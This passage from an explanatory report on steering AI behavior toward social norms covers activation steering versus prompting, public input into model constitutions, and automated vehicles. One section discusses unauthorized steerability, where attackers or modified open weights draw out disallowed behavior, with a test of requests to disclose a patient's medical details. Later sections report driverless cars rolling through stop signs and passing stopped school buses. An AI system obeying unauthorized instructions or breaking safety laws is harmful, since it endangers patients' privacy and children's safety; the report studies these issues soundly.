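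Across six models and 38 sets of questions, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, accounting for about 58% of the variation. In an artificial setting where Bhattarai and Alhanai knew the correct direction, a higher ratio also went with a vector closer to that direction. These are correlations from multiple-choice questions, so they do not prove that better separation causes better steering, or that it helps when a model writes freely.

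A context-dependent norm is likely to do badly on this test. The discreet reply to a patient on the ward leaves out Maria's surgery, while the right reply in the bakery may mention it. If both kinds of example went into one set, the differences would partly cancel out. The hospital would do better to collect examples from one ward and one type of caller, and accept that the vector may not work elsewhere.

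### Vectors compared with prompts

Activation steering needs access to a model's internals, so it is worth using only if it does something that prompting does not. In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared the two methods in a benchmark called AxBench and found that prompting steered models better than any of the activation methods they tested.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* that AxBench took its concepts from descriptions of a model's internal features and did not separate broad aims from detailed ones. Their benchmark has three levels of detail. A model might have to express enthusiasm at the first level, do so in a certain manner, such as sounding celebratory, at the second, and use a particular word, such as "hooray", at the third.

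GPT-4.1 mini scored each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's request and how fluently it read. Xu and colleagues combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which penalizes a low score in any of them. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over language features, personality and sentiment.

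| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Vector from average differences | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector learned by training | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

For broad aims, the two vectors did about as well as the prompt. For exact wording, the vector from average differences was hardly better than no steering. Two other models showed a similar drop. The prompt was also more practical because it did not require a search for the right strength, as the vectors did.

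This suggests that a vector might make an assistant more reserved in general, but that a prompt better conveys a rule with exact parts, such as "say who is covering and when she returns, but never why." The comparison used small models from 2024. Newer models usually follow instructions better, which would tend to favor prompts even more.

Ostermann and colleagues are more favorable to activation steering. They rate methods for adapting models by how far published studies have demonstrated qualities such as reliability, specificity and reversibility. They consider fine-tuning dependable but resource-intensive, hard to undo and prone to unwanted changes elsewhere. They consider prompting easy to reverse and light on resources, but sensitive to wording. They rate steering vectors computed from average differences well on all three qualities. The rating for reversibility is clearly right, because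 switching off the vector restores the original model. The rating for reliability is generous, given the failures that Braun and Ding and colleagues describe.

### Strength, quality and early prediction

A vector that is too weak has no visible effect, and one that is too strong damages the text. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied the range between these extremes using 1.42 million answers from three small models. They combined 150 concepts with 50 prompts and tried many strengths of two kinds of vector. GPT-5-nano labeled an answer as understeered if the concept was missing, oversteered if the answer no longer made sense as a reply, and successful if it expressed the concept and still answered the prompt. For example, if the prompt is a question about what machine learning is and the concept is emojis, an oversteered answer consists only of emojis.

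Success first rose with strength and then fell. Overall, between 11% and 23% of the answers succeeded, depending on the model and method. These figures include many strengths nobody would choose in practice, so they understate what a well-adjusted vector can do. The best strength also varied greatly between concepts and, to a lesser degree, between prompts, which is a more serious problem. For the same kind of vector, one model needed strengths less than a twentieth of those the other two needed. As in the study by Xu and colleagues, surface features such as punctuation were harder to steer than broader qualities.

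Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the model's activations during the first few words. With vectors from average differences, it scored about 0.80 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones, where 1 is perfect. Searching for a good strength takes much less computation with the classifier, because a program can stop a bad attempt after a few words. The classifier could also warn the hospital that an answer was about to go wrong, but at this error rate it would miss some failures and stop some good answers.

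Even successful steering can reduce quality elsewhere, a kind of side effect that Chang and colleagues measured in rewritten texts. In tests by Ding and colleagues, contrastive activation addition had little effect on the Llama models' general reading and knowledge scores, while two other methods consistently lowered them. *AI Steerability 360* tests a different technique, which increases a small model's attention to the instructions in its prompt. Increasing the strength beyond a certain point lowered both the quality of the answers and how well the model followed the instructions, so turning up the strength to correct a missed instruction could make the problem worse.

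### Authorized and unauthorized steerability

A model that responds strongly to instructions may also respond to instructions from the wrong people. Hoscilowicz distinguishes authorized steerability, the ability of a system's builders and legitimate users to reliably get the behavior they intend, from unauthorized steerability, the ability of attackers to get behavior the builders have disallowed. Developers want high authorized steerability and low unauthorized steerability.

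A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can maintain part of this separation. It controls who can change the weights and activations, can watch for misuse and can update its protections, although users can still try to influence the model through their prompts. A developer that publishes the weights gives the hospital more ways to adapt its assistant, but loses most of this control because anyone with a copy can retrain or modify the model.

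Researchers have proposed removing dangerous knowledge from open models or making the models difficult to modify. Hoscilowicz regards resistance to modification as, for now, a deterrent at best. Removing knowledge is a poor fit for most social norms. A developer might remove what a model knows about making a weapon, but an assistant needs to know what people consider private in order to protect their privacy.

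Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment because an authorized instruction can still be unacceptable to the people it affects. For example, if the hospital told its assistant to reveal why employees were absent, Maria would have a reason to object.

Hoscilowicz's experiment varied the content of the instructions but not their apparent source, so it did not measure the two kinds of steerability separately. A tester could put the same request to share Maria's medical details first in the operator's system prompt and then in a caller's message, and do the same with a request to keep them private. A well-designed assistant would follow the privacy request from either source and refuse the caller's request to share the details. Its response to the operator's request to share them would show how much the developer had protected people like Maria.

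## Surveys and public deliberation as sources of norms

In most experiments so far, a developer or research team chose the norm and then tried to move a model toward it. An article in Lawfare objects that a handful of employees at the leading AI companies make such choices through opaque internal processes. Researchers, companies and the government of Taiwan have asked larger groups of people, through methods ranging from an online game to organized discussions among strangers. Little of what they learned has yet changed how a model behaves.

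### The Moral Machine and the German rules

The largest of these surveys was the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016. Each visitor judged 13 scenarios in which a driverless car's brakes had failed and someone would die. A visitor might have to choose between saving three elderly people crossing the street and saving two adults and a child inside the car. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analyzed 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* reports that 2.3 million people took part and that the published analysis covered the 130 countries with at least 100 responses.

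The website varied the characters' age, sex, number and other features at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected visitors' choices. For example, if visitors spare a group 70% of the time when its members are young and 30% of the time when they are old, being young raises the group's chance of being spared by 40 percentage points. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

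Countries with similar answers formed three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster is mostly Latin American. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in Eastern countries and stronger in Southern ones. Southern respondents also favored women more and had a weaker preference for humans over pets. In poorer countries with weaker legal institutions, people were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

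In 2017, a German government ethics commission on automated driving issued rules that put human life ahead of animals and property, as most Moral Machine respondents did. But the rules prohibit distinguishing between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. They also forbid weighing one victim against another, although manufacturers may program cars in general to reduce the number of injuries. A car that followed the survey's worldwide preference for sparing the young would therefore break the German rules. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving contains a similar ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics, so the commission's norm became binding rather than the survey's.

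Critics object that the dilemmas hardly ever occur. A real driver seldom has exactly two options, knows that both are fatal, and still has time to choose. The norms that prevent such situations concern ordinary matters such as speed and following distance, which the survey did not cover. Critics also argue that a majority has no right to decide that old people's lives count for less. Awad and colleagues offered the preferences only as a contribution to developing principles for machines, but the sample is a weakness even for that purpose, because visitors chose to take part and were mostly young, male and educated.

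The forced choice also influenced the answers. The Moral Machine did not let people ask the car to treat everyone equally, regardless of age, gender and status. In 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that people overwhelmingly chose this option when they had it. Khan and colleagues found that language models' answers to questionnaires were similarly sensitive to format.

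### Linking ratings to the people who gave them

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) deals with a more common situation, in which people talk to a chatbot and rate its answers. Developers often train reward models on such ratings without knowing much about the raters. PRISM links each rating to a detailed profile of the rater, including their background and what they say they want from a model. The dataset covers 1,500 people from 75 countries and 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. The researchers concentrated on controversial and value-laden subjects, where they expected people to disagree.

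The profiles matter because they can reveal disagreements between communities that average scores hide. Suppose 60 raters from one community give 80 points to a discreet answer about Maria and 60 to a frank one, while 40 raters from another community give the discreet answer 30 points and the frank one 90. The frank answer has the higher average, 72 to 60, although most raters preferred the discreet one. A developer who recruited only from the first community would choose the discreet answer.

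PRISM shows such disagreements, but developers still have to decide what to do about them. It is also too small to show the norms of most countries it includes. It averages 20 people per country, and most countries have fewer because the United Kingdom and the United States have larger samples that match their censuses.

### From public votes to a trained model

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues turned public opinion into a constitution and trained a model on it. Anthropic collaborated on the work with the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public can help govern technology. According to Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*, the organization took no money from the AI developers it worked with and kept editorial control over the consultations.

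The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, which matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region but could not match them by race. They excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter also excluded some people affected by AI. For example, a patient who has never heard of chatbots may still reach one when phoning a hospital.

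Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants generally had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add one. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. Moderators then cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a constitution cannot fulfil, such as keeping up with current events.

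Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, one of them nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then scored every statement with a formula for agreement across the groups:

group-aware consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose group A has twice as many people as group B, and everyone in A but only half of B agrees with a statement. About 83% of all participants then agree, but the score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which was too low for the constitution. If 90% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.81, which was high enough for inclusion.

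*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula requires more than a simple majority, but it protects only minorities that vote alike often enough to form a group. If 20 participants with a chronic illness disagreed with everyone else about medical privacy, the software would probably spread them across both groups, and their objections would barely lower the score.

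The researchers based the cutoff for including public statements on the number of ideas in Anthropic's standard constitution, not on the vote. The constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, which put the threshold at 0.723. If the constitution had contained more ideas, statements with less support would have qualified. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

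The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more than the standard version did. It also more often described what a model should do, while the standard version focused on what to avoid.

### How the public's model differed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, using the method Bai and colleagues had developed. Everything else was the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seed, so the constitutions are the likely cause of any clear difference between the models.

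The models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school math, and human raters found them about equally helpful. Raters slightly favored one model on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. It is unclear which model they considered safer, because Huang and colleagues label the score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another.

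The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks information. The improvement was relatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. But the model's answers to opinion polls matched Americans' answers less closely, by 2 to 3 points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think it declined to give an opinion more often because the public had asked for impartiality. People may hold strong political views and still not want a chatbot to express them, so a developer can't learn how people want a model to behave just by polling their opinions.

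The models also differed in conversation. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Two of the researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so the examples do not show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows individual principles. In its tests, models followed principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do. This may be a problem for the public's constitution, since more than half of its principles describe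 desired behavior.

When Anthropic released its commercial model Claude 3 in March 2024, it said Claude's constitution now included a principle about disability rights drawn from the exercise.

### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI asked people to judge answers rather than principles. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best behavior may be a matter of opinion, and ranked four possible answers to each.

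OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the document. Some agreement also occurs by chance. If OpenAI compared the answers in pairs, a random ranking would agree with a person's about half the time.

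The company turned disagreements into proposals in two ways. One was automated: a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought the ranking closer to the participants' own. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the assistant to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But a researcher could not read the responses of a much larger group with the same care.

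OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) describes three of the proposals:

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| State clearly that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Rejected because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
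| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI has done more work on safeguards |

The new political wording appears in OpenAI's Model Spec of October 27, 2025, which still restricts targeted political persuasion and erotica. In one example in that version, the assistant writes a paragraph against conversion therapy. This example may reflect the exercise too, since criticism of pseudoscience was one of the areas of disagreement.

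The political change clarified something the earlier text already allowed, and OpenAI did not adopt the two proposals that would have loosened the rules. It had a reason to overrule participants, who judged single answers and did not have to consider how millions of targeted messages might affect an election. But if a survey's design keeps people from considering such effects, the company will always have this reason to overrule them. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It warns that public input is less likely to change the rules with the most authority.

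In March 2026, in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company said it was still investing in collective alignment.

### Citizens' assemblies in Taiwan

People who rank answers on their own have little reason to reconsider their views. In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen to resemble the population discusses a question before making recommendations, so its conclusions are closer to considered opinion than individual rankings are.

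In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, presents one such assembly as a model for AI. In March 2024, AI-generated advertisements were defrauding people across Taiwan. One showed Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, giving investment advice in Mandarin. The government did not want to censor the internet, so it sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do. It then selected 447 people who together matched the population by age, education, region and occupation, and they deliberated in groups of 10. Tang has also said that AI only facilitated the discussions, and that participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea went further.

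Tang reports that parliament unanimously supported new laws within months and that the scam advertisements were gone by 2025. Tang helped lead the government's response and gives no before-and-after figures for the advertisements. The laws might have worked just as well if officials had written them without an assembly. The stronger evidence for the assembly is that elected representatives from every party accepted the result. However, people who answer such a message may care more about the subject than those who ignore it, and matching by age and education does not correct for this.

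The outcome was legislation rather than a change in any model's behavior, so it is closer to what Amodei meant by steering the bus than to steering a single AI system. Other assemblies have dealt with AI models more directly, and Tang mentions collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Jane Suiter, a political scientist who helped design Ireland's citizens' assembly, told Democracy Technologies that she saw potential in online deliberation about AI but worried about who was setting the agenda. Her concern also applies to the surveys. OpenAI chose every prompt its participants saw, and they could not bring up a subject the company had left out. Huang and colleagues wrote the first statements that people voted on, but those statements probably had little influence because participants added hundreds of their own.

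### A council to choose constitutions

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving a representative group of 100 randomly selected people lasting power over AI models in the United States. Members of this "People's AI Constitution Council" would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose, but not write, three constitutions for AI models. AI companies, research organizations, and members of the public who collect 100,000 signatures could propose constitutions. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three chosen by the council.

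Companies could refuse and give up the contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so. He also expects other large customers to prefer models that meet the same standard. Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies, but the experiment failed because few did. Frazier's plan tries to avoid this problem with a small council whose members serve full terms, so it does not depend on mass turnout.

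The council would still depend on others for much of what it knows. Companies would probably write many of the candidate constitutions, and a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would help prepare the training materials and also analyze the candidates. Somebody would also have to check whether a model follows the constitution its developer has adopted. Rhodes and Singer found that the measured rate of violations changes with the judge, so a company's eligibility for a contract could depend on who does the checking.

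In the second half of 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* presented a plan for including the public in decisions about AI. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarizes a report that calls for a system linking local deliberation to international meetings. Microsoft has actually consulted the public by requesting comments on its September 2026 draft code, but open requests mostly attract people and organizations that already have a strong interest in the subject.

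### Asking about a ward's expectations

A national council could decide that assistants should protect medical privacy, but it could not tell a hospital what one ward expects when someone asks about Maria. The hospital could survey its own staff cheaply, but it would need to ask what they believe their colleagues do and expect, as well as what they prefer, because a norm depends partly on those beliefs under Bicchieri's definition. The exercises above mainly asked people about their own preferences.

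Suppose 30 of a ward's 40 nurses see no harm in telling patients about the surgery, but nearly all of them believe their colleagues would disapprove. A vote would favor telling patients, even though the norm on the ward is to say nothing. To detect the difference, the hospital would also have to ask each nurse how many colleagues would tell patients and how many would disapprove of someone who did. It could then show the staff the results, let them discuss the matter and ask again. The nurses might drop a norm that most of them had followed only because they misjudged one another, or decide that Maria's privacy is a good reason to keep it.

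The survey answers would represent only the people who gave them. A survey of the day shift may miss what the night shift expects, and a survey of nurses leaves out patients and their families. Nurses may also give one answer on a questionnaire and another to a worried patient on the phone, and the hospital would learn of the difference only by listening to the calls.

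## Automated vehicles on public roads

Anyone on the sidewalk can watch how an automated car treats people, whereas a hospital has to listen to its AI assistant's calls to find out. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers without a driver in several US cities. The vehicle is the AI system being steered, and Waymo's engineers shape its general behavior mainly through software releases.

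Police citations, videos from school buses and documents from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, record some of the behavior of automated vehicles on public roads. These records concern everyday norms, such as how closely to follow another vehicle and when to stop, rather than fatal dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine experiment.

### A formula for keeping a safe distance

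The law expects drivers to take reasonable care, but a programmer needs something more exact. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, note that the meaning of "reasonable" depends on social norms, which change over time and which courts gradually clarify. Working at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, they proposed one precise interpretation, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), based on five common-sense rules. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or seize the right of way. They should take care where they cannot see far, and avoid an accident whenever they can do so without causing another.

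For the first rule, RSS calculates a minimum distance d from the worst case that the following car has to allow for. The car in front brakes at a rate B. The following car speeds up at a rate a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at a rate of only b until it stops. If v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ the speed of the car in front, then

d = v₁ × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v₁ + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) − v₂² / (2 × B)

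A negative result counts as zero. Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second (72 kilometers per hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 meters per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 meters. If the following car's guaranteed braking is 6 instead of 4, the third term falls to 36.8 and the distance to 22 meters.

At about 20 meters per second, a 40-meter gap lasts two seconds and a 22-meter gap lasts 1.1 seconds. If every car were 5 meters long and kept exactly the minimum distance, a lane could carry about 1,590 cars an hour with the longer gap and 2,670 with the shorter one. But a car that relies on braking at 6 m/s² and manages only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, would need about 18 meters more than it has. This would also endanger the people in the car ahead, who did not choose the risk.

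The required gap also depends on B, the assumed braking rate of the car in front. If B were infinite, the following car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still and leave a gap of 65 meters. The lane would then carry only about 1,020 cars an hour.

When the gap becomes too short, the following car may continue for its response time and must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not start moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows these rules never hits the one in front, provided the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than B. They want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others.

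A regulator who chose the parameters for automated driving would be deciding how much risk to accept in return for faster traffic. Physics can be used to predict the effects of each choice, but not to decide how much risk is acceptable. Local custom also affects the result. Where most drivers leave a gap of one second, a car that leaves two gives others room to cut in, and it has to slow down again each time they do.

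*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates RSS into a formal logic of obligations and permissions. It calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally social" because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted to avoid excessive caution. They reject a rule that would let a car change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust, because in most societies such a car would block traffic.

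### Rolling stops and assertive driving

In October 2020, Tesla began releasing a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which still required a human driver to supervise. Tesla's engineers had deliberately programmed the software to be able to roll through stop signs. At an intersection where every road had a stop sign and a low speed limit, the car could continue at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists. Many human drivers do the same, although traffic law requires a full stop.

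NHTSA raised the matter with Tesla in January 2022. Within weeks, Tesla had agreed to recall nearly 54,000 cars and was switching the feature off with a wireless update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes caused by the feature. It could correct the behavior quickly because the feature was a separate function that engineers could disable, but the feature had already existed for about 15 months.

Most drivers probably expect others to roll through an empty intersection, which is an empirical expectation in Bicchieri's sense. The regulator still enforced the written rule. Tesla's cars then followed the law more closely but drove a little less like the cars around them, so a driver close behind might not expect a full stop.

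Waymo changed its cars' driving to fit local custom more closely. In 2025, its managers told journalists that they had made the cars more assertive because very passive cars disrupted traffic in busy cities such as San Francisco. Here too, the developer deliberately set the behavior in software, and other road users noticed the change. Waymo considered the change an improvement and had nothing to correct, so this case doesn't show how long a correction takes. Outsiders also can't tell from such accounts which settings changed or by how much.

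Assertive driving can be legal, but traffic law is harder to enforce against a car without a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo car for an illegal U-turn and had no driver to ticket. It is unclear whether the turn had anything to do with the new driving style. Since July 2026, a California law has let police issue a notice to the company instead.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

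In Waymo's most closely documented case, its cars' programmed behavior accidentally departed from written law. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, and must stay stopped until the bus stops signaling. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some of its cars drove on too soon. The software had features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Afterwards, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off.

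Each rule was reasonable by itself, and the one about priority vehicles was in place before the predictions changed. The failure was a side effect of that change, and a developer who tested only whether the new predictions were more accurate could easily have missed it.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on September 22. A driverless car came out of a side street and stopped beside a bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from the media. Waymo's monitoring also recorded an incident that day, which the company later identified as the first known case of the fault.

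| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release is running on most of Waymo's driverless cars |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 affected cars |
| November 24 | NHTSA asks Waymo about 19 incidents reported by Austin's school district |
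| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |
| January 12, 2026 | A car with the fix passes a bus in Austin |
| January 23 | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens a separate investigation |
| November 6 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo took 56 days from the first known incident to fix every car, and only 18 of those days came after it decided to act. It owns all the cars, so it did not have to wait for customers to install the fix. The formal recall came after the repair.

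The school district noticed the problem independently. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that cameras on Austin's buses recorded the violations. In a November 2025 email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving while children were traveling to and from school, as the district had requested. Stopping at those times would have been a crude but reliable way to steer the system's behavior. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes a district spokesperson as saying that Waymo had refused.

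### Incidents after the fix

The January 12 incident had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three human drivers then passed the bus in another lane. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a fourth driver passed before the worker replied "No". The car then drove on, and a fifth human driver followed it.

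Waymo's fix changed how the software ranked two rules, but it could not prevent a person from giving the wrong answer. Steering the car therefore also meant training and checking the people who advised it, which is why Basir includes the organization in the controlled system. The five human drivers also show the danger of learning norms only from observed traffic. A car that copied what most drivers did that morning would have learned to pass the bus, although the law required it to stop and parents expected it to.

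Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had completed its fix. NHTSA will examine what caused the later incidents in a query covering 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behavior and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

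Both statements could be true, and neither shows how well the fix worked. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the year after it, 60% would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 2.5. A fair comparison would also account for school holidays and changes in fleet size. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because NHTSA's filing keeps Waymo's incident counts confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an unsigned blog post based on the filing.

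Waymo's explanation may also be incomplete. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, but Waymo traces the fault to software it did not deploy widely until September. Any violation before then must have had another cause.

### What the public record can measure

Field records are good evidence that a behavior occurs on real roads. The bus videos show failures that occurred despite Waymo's pre-release tests and millions of miles of earlier driving. The records are much weaker evidence of how often a behavior occurs, because estimating a rate requires knowing how often the behavior could have occurred.

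Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He said human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year, compared with about two dozen by Waymo's cars. But there are far more human drivers. If a city had 500,000 ordinary cars and 200 robotaxis, 10,000 violations would be one for every 50 ordinary cars, and 24 would be one for about every 8 robotaxis. A per-car comparison would be unfair to the robotaxis, though, because they drive many more hours a day. The best measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times every week but gives no exact figure for Austin.

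Reporting rules also affect which events become public. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency opened that investigation after a crash report, which a standing federal order requires companies to submit. The order does not require reports of traffic violations that don't involve a crash. The bus incidents became public because children were present and the buses had cameras, but nobody routinely records a car that follows too closely or pushes into a line of traffic.

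The rate of rare accidents is hard to measure even with perfect reporting. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours, or one per 30 million miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. A system with that same rate would still have a 37% chance of completing 30 million miles without a fatal accident. They thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer, which would require about 30 billion miles of evidence. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that pace, 30 billion miles would take almost 290 years.

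They also argued that any change to the driving software makes the earlier mileage less informative. Waymo's experience supports this. Its cars passed 100 million total miles in July 2025, a month before the release that caused the trouble with school buses.

A good overall safety record can also hide a violation of one norm. When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Even if that figure is right, it does not measure whether the cars stop for school buses.

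Regulators can demand information that the public cannot see, and NHTSA can order a recall. Lung and Carlson (2026) explain in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, but that companies usually adopt them. The company controls the recordings, the software history and most of the figures that everyone else needs to judge its claims.

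### A careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It resembles the existing test for careless driving, which compares a driver with a competent and careful one. The principles must also aim to make roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles.

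The Act also requires a self-driving vehicle to be capable of traveling legally, so a company could not defend an unlawful maneuver just by showing that most people do it. But "careful and competent" does not specify a following distance or how assertively a car should merge, so regulators, and eventually courts, will have to decide what such a driver would do. In 2025, the government said it planned to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well the Act works.

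An accident in California shows why it matters which human driver an automated car is compared with. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

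Waymo's comparison assumes a human who was already driving at 17 miles per hour, but a careful driver might have slowed down earlier after seeing the double-parked car and the other children nearby. The fourth RSS rule, on places with poor visibility, covers this situation. A car that reacts faster than any person can still approach a school in a way that people there consider careless. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave around schools at these times, as well as how this car responded after the collision.

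### An experiment on who goes first

Public records rarely capture how a driver and a pedestrian settle who will go first. Yang, Liu and colleagues studied this with a computer game in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (July 2026). One player controlled a car and the other a pedestrian whose paths crossed. Each started with 50 points and spent some by speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross received 50 more. If they collided, the car's player ended with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150.

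The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people and compared the successful ones with the rest. They identified three principles:

- Outcome predictability means that both players can soon tell who will go first. The researchers measured uncertainty with entropy, which is about 1.6 bits when three outcomes are equally likely and about 0.6 when one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each.
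- Value alignment means that one player claims priority while the other yields. The researchers expressed how much each player valued the other's score as an angle, from 0° for a selfish player to 90° for an altruistic one. In good games, the two angles added up to about 90°. Two players at 20° would both race ahead, and two at 70° would both hold back.
- Advantage awareness means that the player with the better starting position or speed usually goes first.

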